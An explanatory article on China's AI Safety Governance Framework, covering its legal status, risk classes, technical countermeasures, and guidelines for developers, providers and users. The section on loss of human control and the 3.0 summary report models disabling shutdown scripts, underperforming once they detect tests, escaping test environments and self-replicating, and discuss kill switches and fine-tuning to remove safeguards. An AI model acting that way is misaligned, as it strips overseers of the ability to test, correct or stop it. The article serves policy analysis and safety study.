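# Technical countermeasures and safety guidelines in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

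## What the framework is and what legal force it has

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends ways to reduce them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, publishes it. Its advice ranges from filtering training data to how ordinary people should use chatbots. TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024. Most of the document's present form dates from Framework 2.0, issued on 15 September 2025. The current version is Framework 3.0, issued on 14 September 2026.

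None of the three versions is a law. The document still has some influence because the regulator that guides its drafting also writes binding AI rules.

### Who wrote it

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that oversees the internet and data, guided the work on Framework 2.0. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, organised it and brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies. In its announcement, the CAC called the result a "technical document" of TC260; an English translation appears in the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

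TC260 and CNCERT/CC both sit under the CAC, according to Sheehan and Singer's 2025 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 include government-linked technical organisations, research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, so some of the firms that would have to carry out the advice helped write it. Their involvement probably makes the advice more practicable and perhaps less demanding, though the acknowledgements do not show who proposed or removed a given line.

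The drafting team changed for Framework 3.0. According to the official notice on Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026), TC260 itself organised the work, again under the CAC's guidance, with contributors including the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. CNCERT/CC is not among the bodies named.

The framework's intended audience is unclear. TC260 published it in both Chinese and English, and presented version 1.0 as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal. Sheehan and Singer nonetheless think 2.0 is meant mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They note that it was launched at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the United Nations General Assembly met the following week, and that version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards. The standards are better evidence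 than the launch date, which may have been routine, since all three versions came out during the annual cybersecurity week.

### How the parts fit together

Framework 2.0 starts with general principles, classifies AI risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures, adds governance measures, and ends with safety guidelines and appendices.

A technical countermeasure is an engineering step against a named risk. For example, TC260 notes in 2.0 that training data may contain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the matching countermeasure is to keep sensitive data from those fields out of the training set. Sheehan and Singer see this pairing of risks and countermeasures as the core of the document. Governance measures are steps for government, industry bodies or society, such as setting up a system to assess AI safety. The safety guidelines are advice to those who develop,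 deploy, operate or use AI, and Geopolitechs counts more than thirty of them in 2.0. The same risk can therefore appear in several places, each written for a different reader, such as an engineer, an official or a company that runs a service.

Version 1.0 had four principles, on tolerance for innovation, quick adjustment to new risks, the joint use of technical and managerial tools, and international cooperation. TC260 added a fifth in version 2.0, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. An appendix on trustworthy AI supports this principle by recommending that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". The China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) says this appendix "mandates" human control, but that verb is too strong because the text has no legal force.

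### Three classes of risk, five levels

The framework groups risks by where they come from. The current text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), defines the classes most clearly. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology itself (models, algorithms, data or computing facilities). One example is hallucination, in which a model makes up a false statement and presents it as fact. Application risks arise when people use AI wrongly or for harm, as when someone with little technical skill describes a cyberattack in plain language and an AI system carries it out. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, such as a fall in demand for human labour.

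The risk classes overlap, and loss of human control is the clearest example. Framework 3.0 treats a model that deceives its testers or refuses an instruction as an inherent risk, an agent that starts a cyberattack on its own while pursuing a legitimate task as an application risk, and AI that escapes human control entirely as a derivative risk. A risk's class indicates where its countermeasures appear in the document, not how serious the risk is.

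Version 1.0 of the framework did not treat derivative risks as a separate class. The contents page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists only two headings in the chapter on risks, "AI's inherent safety risks" and "Safety risks in AI applications". DLA Piper's law firm summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), also lists only these two classes, whereas Geopolitechs attributes all three to version 1.0.

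The confusion is understandable because several risks that 2.0 classes as derivative were already in 1.0, under the "ethical risks" of AI applications: disruption of the traditional social order, wider discrimination, and AI that becomes uncontrollable. But two of the examples Geopolitechs gives for 1.0, data centres' electricity use and students' loss of creativity, are not in that version's list of risks. Geopolitechs seems to have attributed 2.0's categories to the earlier text.

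Version 2.0 introduced a scale for risk severity. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of its use.

On those factors, a film recommender with a few hundred users would presumably rank far below a system that helps to run a power grid. Most real cases are harder to rank, and Sheehan and Singer call the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects each sector's regulators to adapt it. The committee has also begun to specify the grading method, publishing a draft national standard on classification and grading in July 2026. *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, from the consultancy publication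 China Briefing, says that a developer or operator would grade an application by how likely and how severe a harm is. Where more than one level could apply, the strictest would count.

### What changed between the versions

| | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three |
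| Grading | Concept of grading AI systems only | Five risk levels, three factors | Same three factors; grading principles in an appendix |
| Guidelines arranged by | Four kinds of actor | Four stages of an AI system's life | The same four stages |
| Notable additions | | Principle on loss of control; appendix on trustworthy AI | Appendix on AI agents; section on regulatory sandboxes |

For anyone applying the guidelines, the most important change in version 2.0 is that it organises them by stage of a system's life: research and development, deployment, operation, and use. Version 1.0 organised them by audience, with separate advice for model and algorithm developers, AI service providers, "users in key areas" and general users. Key-area users, also called key-sector users, are organisations where a failure would harm the public, such as government departments and operators of critical infrastructure.

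SESEC welcomes the new order, saying it matches how companies build products and leaves fewer gaps. But under 2.0 an organisation first has to work out which stages it is involved in, whereas under 1.0 a ministry or a power company could turn to one short chapter addressed to it. A hospital that adapts a model, installs it and lets its doctors use it is involved in at least three stages. The current version, 3.0, keeps the four stages in its guidelines, and one of its principles still calls for a clear division of responsibility among developers, service providers and system users.

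In Framework 3.0, TC260 responds to a change in the technology by giving AI agents their own heading among the application risks. Agents plan tasks and carry them out with software tools, rather than only answering as a chatbot does. The heading covers four kinds of failure: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, also has a heading.

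In a box in the chapter on risks, TC260 also describes the kind of industry reports that worried the drafters. In these reports, some models disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, others deliberately performed worse once they detected a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The new appendix on managing agent risk fills nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the grading principles and two for trustworthy AI.

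The other addition is a section on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision and within limits, so that mistakes stay small. TC260 ties the idea to its first principle, that new applications should have room for error but harm to the public, national security or human survival calls for prompt action.

State media have also stressed a division of labour in 3.0. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, says government should improve rules, standards and monitoring, and companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. An executive of a cybersecurity industry alliance suggested that industry bodies compile case studies, share incident notices and set their own standards. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, which helped to draft 3.0,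 acknowledged that China still lacks regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Some of the framework's advice therefore cannot yet be routinely checked.

### No duties, no penalties, no enforcing body

The framework imposes no legal duties, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of enforcing it. The contents page of 3.0 has chapters on principles, risks, countermeasures, governance measures and guidelines, and none on supervision or sanctions. In *China*, an overview of version 1.0, the lawyer Zhang described that version as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. Sheehan and Singer say that 2.0 is "not a binding regulatory document".

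China has mandatory national standards, marked GB, and recommended ones, marked GB/T, which are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract relies on them. A TC260 technical document ranks below both. A company that ignores one of the framework's guidelines breaks no rule by doing so. If the same conduct violates a law such as the Personal Information Protection Law, that law determines the penalty.

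Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed version 3.0 of the framework on the state broadcaster China Central Television. In English excerpts published in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen accepts that the framework is not mandatory but calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. In the Chinese transcript, published in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares the framework to a ruler that a regulator can use to measure a company, and says companies had better measure themselves first. Wen also argues that consumers will trust a firm more if it follows the guidance voluntarily.

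This is a scholar's expectation of how regulators will behave, and Wen cited no case of a regulator using the framework this way. It is plausible, first, because voluntary texts do acquire force in China. China Briefing reports that regulators often use recommended standards as the technical benchmark for compliance with binding laws, although the framework ranks below those standards. Second, in the report by 央广网, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the bodies that drafted 3.0, described an evaluation system that combines companies' self-assessments and third-party verification with spot checks by regulators. Li did not say under which rule regulators would make these checks or what would happen if a company failed one.

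Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to its closest foreign counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Both documents are non-regulatory guidance that may later feed into standards or regulation, but the two researchers expect the Chinese system to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools "much faster".

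China's institutions give some reason to agree, since one regulator guides the framework, oversees TC260, the committee that writes the standards, and issues binding rules of its own. The pace of the work so far is another reason. Four months after version 1.0 was released, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force before the end of 2025. Ten days after the release of 2.0, TC260 called for organisations to help draft the grading standard, and the draft was out within ten months. However, China Briefing notes that national standards of this type are generally recommended rather than mandatory, so even the finished grading standard would probably not bind anyone until a law, a regulator or a contract relied on it.

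## Technical countermeasures and governance measures, risk by risk

Framework 2.0 is voluntary, so its effect depends largely on whether engineers and officials who want to follow it can work out what to do. Some of its countermeasures are established techniques with a large research literature, while others mostly describe a desired outcome.

### Opaque and fragile models

A large AI model produces its answers from billions of numbers set during training, and its developers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Many models are also fragile. For example, a few stickers on a road sign can make an image-recognition system misread it. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) lists robustness and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to cause errors) among the technical risks in version 2.0. Geopolitechs' list of the framework's technical measures includes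 explainability for the first problem and adversarial training for the second.

Explainability is a loose term that covers different kinds of methods. Some estimate which parts of an input mattered most, such as which entries in a loan application led to a refusal. Others examine the model's internal activity. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a social enterprise with an office in Beijing, lists a 2025 paper from Renmin University, Zhejiang University and Alibaba that does this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents the internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers then try to label those features.

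Adversarial training has an exact mathematical form. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make its average error L small on inputs x with correct answers y. Adversarial training aims instead for

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is a change to the input and ε is the largest change allowed. At each step the computer searches for the small change that does the most damage, then adjusts the parameters so that the model gets the altered example right as well. With chatbots it is hard to say what counts as a small change to a sentence, so developers more often collect prompts that get past the safeguards and train the model to refuse them.

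The method mainly protects against the kinds of attack the developer thought to include, and a larger ε tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. A developer therefore needs to know which attacks to cover, how large ε should be and how many failures are tolerable, which the name of a technique doesn't specify. Explainability is even harder, because researchers have no agreed measure of a good explanation.

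The advice is conventional. Han Honggui, a computer science dean at Beijing University of Technology, also recommended adversarial training and more transparency, according to Concordia AI's summary of his essay in the Central Party School's newspaper. Han was addressing a wider set of attacks, including poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs, would not by itself remove a backdoor.

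### Weapons knowledge in the training data

In a passage of 2.0 that Jiang quotes, TC260 warns that extremists or terrorists could use AI models to obtain weapons knowledge from the models' training data, and might even design, make and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably learn dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses. The countermeasure is to exclude sensitive data on these fields, as well as on missiles, from the training data.

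A developer could do this in two passes. Software first searches the training set for terms associated with weapons, and a smaller AI model then scores each document it finds for how much it would help someone build one. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen cut-off. The cut-off is hard to choose because lowering it to catch more weapons knowledge also removes more ordinary chemistry and virology. The line in 2.0 does not define "sensitive", set a cut-off or specify a test that the finished model should pass. It does not assign responsibility either, though in practice only the developer who assembles the training data can filter it.

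Clean training data would also address only part of the stated risk. TC260 mentions systems with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents when a user asks a question and passes them to the model. A model that was not trained on a dangerous paper can still summarise it if the search finds it. The service operator would also have to filter the document store or the answers.

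Filtering training data cannot remove what a model has already learned. Some Chinese researchers are working on "unlearning" to do this, and Concordia AI describes a method from Peking and Tsinghua universities. Older approaches raise the model's error on unwanted material, which tends to suppress the knowledge without erasing it. The newer method applies a projection to the model's internal vectors, deleting their components in certain directions. Many different vectors become identical after projection, so the originals cannot be calculated from the result. The researchers tested the method on school science subjects and on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and it did better than the alternatives. They report that retraining cannot recover the erased information, but an attacker might still teach the model the same facts again.

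Filters built for text do not cover every relevant model. In the same newsletter, Concordia AI describes SafeProtein, a project by Chinese and American universities that tested protein-generating models against 429 known toxins and viral proteins. Attacks succeeded up to 70% of the time, often making a model regenerate harmful proteins despite its safety filters. Biologists have legitimate uses for data on toxins and viruses, so a developer of such a model could not simply exclude all of it.

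### Defects and misuse of open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify; TC260 calls such models open-source. Version 2.0 warns that a flaw in a popular base model can pass into the many products that other companies build on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The discussion is notable because the government had generally supported open models.

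They are less impressed by TC260's remedy, which they call "unsatisfying". TC260 proposes only to strengthen the assessment of "security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". They are right, partly because the remedy addresses only one of the two dangers. Assessing how flaws spread could help a company that adapts a model in good faith, but it would not stop a criminal, who wants a model without safeguards and has no reason to assess anything.

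*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that nobody, including the original developer, can recall a model after its release, and that users can get round its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind leading closed models in capability but far behind them on safety.

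A useful assessment therefore has to take place before release. The developer could fine-tune its own model on harmful examples, as an attacker would, and measure how much dangerous help the resulting model gives. To study inherited defects, testers could adapt the base model in several typical ways and check whether a known flaw remains after each. In its one line, TC260 does not specify what result should stop a release, or whether this work falls to the base model's developer, the company that adapts the model or the website that hosts the download.

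TC260 could have named some existing engineering defences. Concordia AI reports on one from South China University of Technology, called self-degraded defence, which trains a model to answer harmful requests with something harmless and irrelevant. A request for bomb-making instructions, for example, might get a recipe for coffee. If an attacker then fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers, its general ability to follow instructions breaks down. The method beat other approaches on several benchmarks, but an attacker could start from a different model that lacks it.

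Political support for open release probably explains some of TC260's restraint. On 17 July 2026, the day after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to encourage open source, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not regard the open release of Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 or DeepSeek V4 as an unacceptable risk. There is also pressure for limits inside China. Legal scholars and industry figures, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that dangerous misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks" and suggested "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced ones. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described the new AI export controls China had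 introduced that year as "not the end of open weight".

### Loss of human control

The most speculative risk in 2.0 is that AI escapes human control. TC260 writes that it cannot rule out a sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, with "risks of vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang). It suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" as a countermeasure for "extreme situations".

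Circuit breakers in other fields act automatically. For an AI agent, monitoring software might track how many computers the agent is using or how often it tries to obtain new passwords, and halt it when the number passes a limit. One-click control presumably means a stop button for a human operator. Either mechanism has to end the AI system's running programs, cancel its access rights and cut its network connection, and the system must not be able to alter the mechanism. TC260's wording does not specify what counts as an extreme situation, how fast the stop should work or who should control the stop button. Who controls it matters when a company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, because the original developer cannot switch that model off.

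Stopping an AI agent could fail if it has copied itself to another machine, because the copy would keep running after an operator stopped the original. In an experiment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Concordia AI summarises, researchers placed AI agents in situations that might lead them to copy themselves, such as a surge in workload or a cut in their operating resources. More than half of the 21 language models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The researchers designed the situations to bring this out, so the result does not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building kill switches, and that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

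*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition of "loss of control" for AI in the Chinese literature. The glossary distinguishes a system that no longer works according to set rules or human wishes from a situation in which humans can no longer steer it. A circuit breaker can stop a misbehaving system only while people can still reach it, so measures to prevent the loss of that access have to come earlier.

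The first principle in the appendix on trustworthy AI is relevant to that earlier stage. It is that "a human control system should be established at critical stages", so that people keep the final decision. Unlike a stop button, which interrupts a system that is already acting, a right of final decision requires the system to wait for approval. For example, a developer could let an agent read files and draft messages freely but hold every payment or deletion until a person confirms it. The principle does not define a critical stage or specify how much time or information the person needs. Someone who must approve hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them. According to Jiang, the appendix also covers value alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match human values. No accepted test can confirm that a developer has achieved this.

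Two months before TC260 issued 2.0, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released more precise guidance, the voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), it contains detailed thresholds for cyberattack capabilities, biological threats and loss of control. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should add protection and oversight before proceeding. Several leading AI developers have also published voluntary plans for evaluating and controlling their most advanced models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most of these plans focus on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. TC260 thus shared these developers' concerns, but its provisions on weapons data and emergency stops do not include comparable thresholds.

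### Governance measures, and who has to act first

Companies can begin some of the governance measures in 2.0 alone, while others depend on something that only the state can supply.

| Measure in Framework 2.0 | What a company can do now | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety assessment system | Test its own models | Common tests, pass marks and recognised evaluators |
| Ethics review | Set up a committee or use an outside centre | The state's list of activities that need a second review |
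| Open-source and supply-chain security | Record and check the outside models, code and data it uses | Nothing essential |
| Traceability of AI-generated content | Mark its output | Nothing essential, as binding labelling rules exist |
| Shared risk databases | Keep records of its own incidents | A body to run the database and rules on confidentiality |
| International cooperation | Take part in technical exchanges | Agreements between governments |

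The assessment system is the most important of these because it could supply the tests and thresholds that the technical countermeasures lack. Sheehan and Singer also single it out, but they warn that the science of measuring AI risks is immature everywhere and that China lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, those from the most advanced models. In its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, similarly acknowledges that defences for AI are still exploratory and that testing is getting harder.

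In a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan said that Chinese labs' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near the level" of American labs' testing. He explained that Chinese companies already face so many regulatory obligations that they do not add voluntary tests. If he is right, an assessment system would improve matters only if it covered frontier risks directly. China's first national standards on AI security concentrate on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, and do little to cover frontier risks. TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposals for more standards in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

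Ethics review is further along. *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes rules that let a company use either its own ethics committee or a qualified outside centre. Regulators were also preparing a list of high-risk activities, such as work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, that require a second review by experts. Without this list, a company can hold the first review but can't tell whether it needs a second.

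Supply-chain security is the easiest measure for a company to start on its own. A firm that records which base model each of its products uses can quickly find the affected products when someone reports a flaw. This would be a modest, practical way to deal with defects that spread from open-weight models, and more useful for that purpose than the technical countermeasure. Traceability means being able to tell where AI-generated content came from. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Jiang that 2.0's emphasis on labelling and traceability is in line with American and European approaches.

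Sharing risk information is awkward for companies because reporting a weakness reveals it to competitors and regulators. A shared database would need rules that make reporting safe. Industry bodies could run one, and they have some experience with joint efforts. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

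Version 1.0 covered international cooperation only in general terms, such as openness and sharing good practice. Version 2.0 names the forums in which China wants to advance common rules, including the United Nations, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, according to Geopolitechs. TC260 also wants countries to share information about new AI threats. Sheehan thinks that Chinese and American specialists could usefully exchange fairly general information about how they test models, but he acknowledged in the ChinaTalk interview that learning how to test for a dangerous capability may also help a country to build it.

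### How seriously China takes the extreme risks

Hong regards the discussion of extreme risks as one of the most important changes in version 2.0. In a Chinese-language commentary that Sheehan and Singer cite, he writes that it made existential risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and the evolution of uncontrollable behaviour, a policy consideration. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said on the CAC's website that the new aim of keeping AI under human control was a "major leap". The CAC guided the drafting, so its website is not a neutral source, but Wang's description of what changed is accurate enough.

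Sheehan and Singer agree that the attention to these risks is new but question how high a priority they are. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. Control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect it to remain the top priority. They also think China currently gives more weight to development than to risk.

Some of the drafters may not have had a settled view. Sheehan recalled on ChinaTalk that in September 2025 he asked people involved in 2.0 what its new safety passages meant. They said the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. This would explain why TC260 could describe a danger at length and then offer only one vague line on how to counter it.

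Other Chinese documents from the following months are consistent with this. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The government's arms control white paper mentioned AI in connection with dual-use chemicals but left out the other weapons risks TC260 had listed.

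Observers disagree about why Chinese officials have been relatively sceptical about weapons misuse. On ChinaTalk, Sheehan suggested that China worries less than the United States about attacks by foreign terrorists, a theory he called "half-baked". Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, rejected this, arguing that the Communist Party plans for the worst more than any regime he knows. He attributes the difference to Chinese assumptions about how much AI adds to what attackers can already do. His explanation is more hopeful for the framework's countermeasures, because better evidence about AI's capabilities could change those assumptions.

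Official attention to loss of control and the biological risks of AI appears to have grown during 2026. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both. Concordia AI's own monitoring of advanced models had found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

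## What developers, providers, key-sector users and the public are told to do

The framework ends with safety guidelines organized around tasks, such as training a model or running a service, rather than around the risks and policy goals that its countermeasures and governance measures address. The guidelines include some of the most concrete advice in the document.

### The four stages in version 2.0

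Version 2.0 names its four stages after activities and does not specify who should act at each one. The table lists the examples that Geopolitechs chose from version 2.0 beside the closest advice in version 1.0, where TC260 (2024) wrote a separate list for each kind of actor. The column on who acts is inferred from the kind of work involved.

| Stage in 2.0 | Example from 2.0 | Who would have to act | Closest advice in 1.0, and its audience |
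|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A way to return to an earlier version | The model's developer, and any firm that retrains the model | Commercial versions should be able to revert (developers) |
| Building and deployment | Checks for vulnerabilities in third-party tools | The firm that builds the product, and the organisation that installs it | Stronger supply-chain security (key-sector users) |
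| Operation and management | Logging and watermarking | Whoever runs the service | Real-time risk monitoring (service providers) |
| Access and use | Guidance on sensitive data and overuse | The user, and the provider that writes the guidance | No needless entry of sensitive information; steps against excessive use (general users) |

Version rollback lets a company undo a faulty update. For an AI product, the company has to keep the old parameters, settings and standing instructions, because changing any of them can change the answers. An outsider can test rollback fairly easily by asking the company to restore last month's version and run a fixed set of questions through it.

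Third-party tools include the code libraries that load the model and the plug-ins that connect it to other software. The builder checks them by listing every component with its version number and comparing the list with public databases of known flaws. This check will not reveal a flaw that nobody has reported, or a backdoor hidden in the model's parameters. Researchers keep finding new flaws after a product launches, so whoever runs the product has to repeat the check.

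A log records what went into the system, what came out, when, and which version produced it. A watermark is a hidden signal in the output. In one common method for text, software uses a secret key to mark a fraction γ of the vocabulary as "favoured" before the model picks each word, and nudges the model towards those words. A detector that has the key counts the favoured words, g, in a passage of T words and calculates

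z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If γ is 0.5, a person writing 200 words would use about 100 favoured words by chance. A count of 130 gives a z of about 4.2, which would very rarely happen by chance. Paraphrasing weakens the signal, and a short message may have too few words for a verdict. Someone also has to choose how high z must be to count as proof.

Another of Jiang's examples from 2.0 is unusually specific about where it applies. Government offices that publish information and officials who collect judicial evidence should use deepfake detection tools, then verify the source of suspicious material and cross-check it. The cross-check is essential because most of a detector's alarms can be false when fakes are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pieces of evidence are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine items. It would flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine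 items, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false.

The four lists in version 1.0 already contained 35 guidelines, including version rollback. Geopolitechs therefore overstates the contrast when it likens 1.0 to a declaration and 2.0 to an instruction manual, citing its count of more than thirty measures in 2.0. If 2.0 is more of a manual, it must be because its individual measures are more specific, as the advice on deepfakes is.

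### Developers and service providers in version 1.0

Version 1.0 contains ten guidelines for developers, four of which concern testing. TC260 asks developers to define each test's purpose and scope, build varied test data, and write down the rules and methods. It also asks them to measure how well the product tolerates outside interference, and to finish with a report that analyses the problems and proposes improvements. This is a reasonable outline of a test programme, but it sets no pass mark. It also calls for test data covering "all kinds of application scenarios", which is feasible for a system that reads number plates but not for a general chatbot.

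The other six guidelines cover ethics, lawful data sources, the security of the training environment, bias, readiness for the legal requirements of each target market, and version control. Developers should also handle user data properly when they shut down a product.

Much of the advice for service providers concerns disclosure and contracts. A provider should publish what its product can and cannot do, and list the prohibited uses in the service agreement. The agreement should also reserve the provider's right to step in or end the service if a customer misuses it. The provider should review the developer's statement of responsibility so that it can trace responsibility back through every model inside the product. While the service runs, the provider should monitor risks in real time, keep a minimum level of function during a fault or an attack, and promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities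 to the authorities.

One guideline for providers could undermine the others. TC260 wants providers to use consent forms and service agreements to support users in taking on "responsibilities of supervision and control". A careful provider would explain to customers what to watch for, but a less careful one could treat this as permission to shift responsibility onto them through a form that few people read.

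### Key-sector users, and where their advice went

Version 1.0 has nine guidelines for key-sector users. Before adopting AI, these organisations should assess its long-term effects in the intended setting, grade the risk, and understand how the product processes and protects data.

Several of the nine guidelines are ordinary information security measures. TC260 recommends strong passwords, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), limits on access to data, backup and recovery plans, and encryption of sensitive material. The organisation should also strengthen its network and supply-chain security to avoid interruptions to its work.

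Framework 2.0 advises key-sector users to keep AI systems under human authorisation and regularly audit whether they are safe, reliable and controllable. Users should not rely completely on AI for decisions, and they should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. They should also record and study each case in which staff reject the AI's decision.

This record of rejections is probably the most useful item on the list, because staff create it during their daily work with little extra effort. If staff at a benefits office overrule the system in 4% of all cases but in 25% of those involving disabled applicants, the office knows where to look for a fault. A rate close to zero is harder to interpret, since the system may be very good or the staff may have stopped checking it.

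In version 1.0's technical countermeasures, TC260 also calls for AI systems in key sectors to have efficient emergency controls. Under governance measures, it proposes registering systems used in specific industries and setting requirements for particular users.

Version 2.0 has no separate list for key-sector users. Some of the content of the nine items reappears elsewhere, though neither Geopolitechs nor SESEC traces each one. The advice on deepfakes still covers government offices and the justice system, but it is now in the guidelines arranged by stage. The appendix on trustworthy AI includes a principle on human control that is similar to the call for human authorisation but applies to AI systems in every sector. Sheehan and Singer note that the drafters want each sector's regulator to adapt the risk-grading scheme, so part of that work has moved to regulators.

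In October 2025, Lin (2025) reported in *New Stage in China's Digital Governance Transformation* that the CAC had also released a guideline on deploying large AI models across government operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. According to the translation's introduction, the CAC encourages offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, but warns them against adopting models carelessly and urges lower-level governments to use the same systems as their superiors. The CAC does not explain how an office should choose a model.

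A ministry may therefore have more guidance than it did in 2024. But the CAC wrote this document for government, so it gives hospitals and power companies no list comparable to the nine guidelines they could once consult.

### General users, and how precise the advice is

The six guidelines for general users in version 1.0 advise people to choose products from reputable providers, read the terms of service, and have realistic expectations of what AI can judge. People should also avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily, avoid products with poor privacy practices, watch for cyberattacks, and guard against excessive use, particularly by minors. This advice is sensible, but nobody could check whether the public follows it, and much of it requires knowledge that ordinary users lack. For example, few people can tell from a privacy policy whether a company will train its next model on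 their conversations.

The guidelines in both versions range from actions that an outsider could check, through general aims, to appeals to good sense.

| Precision | From version 1.0 | From version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable action | Multi-factor authentication; written test reports; a contract clause on misuse | Version rollback; checks on third-party tools; logging |
| General aim | "Reliable alignment algorithms"; effective supervision of AI's behaviour | Human control at critical stages (from the appendix) |
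| Appeal to good sense | Choosing reputable providers; awareness of cybersecurity risks | Avoiding overuse |

Roughly half of the 35 guidelines in version 1.0 include something an outsider could check. Several combine an action with an aim, so another reader's count might differ slightly. The checkable ones are spread fairly evenly across developers, providers and key-sector users, with none for the general public. This seems appropriate, since organisations have the staff and records to show what they did.

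Even the checkable guidelines are loose, because none of the 35 contains a number. Providers should report "promptly" and developers should test "regularly", so a developer that tests once every three years could claim to comply. An inspector could confirm that a test report exists without learning whether the product is safe enough.

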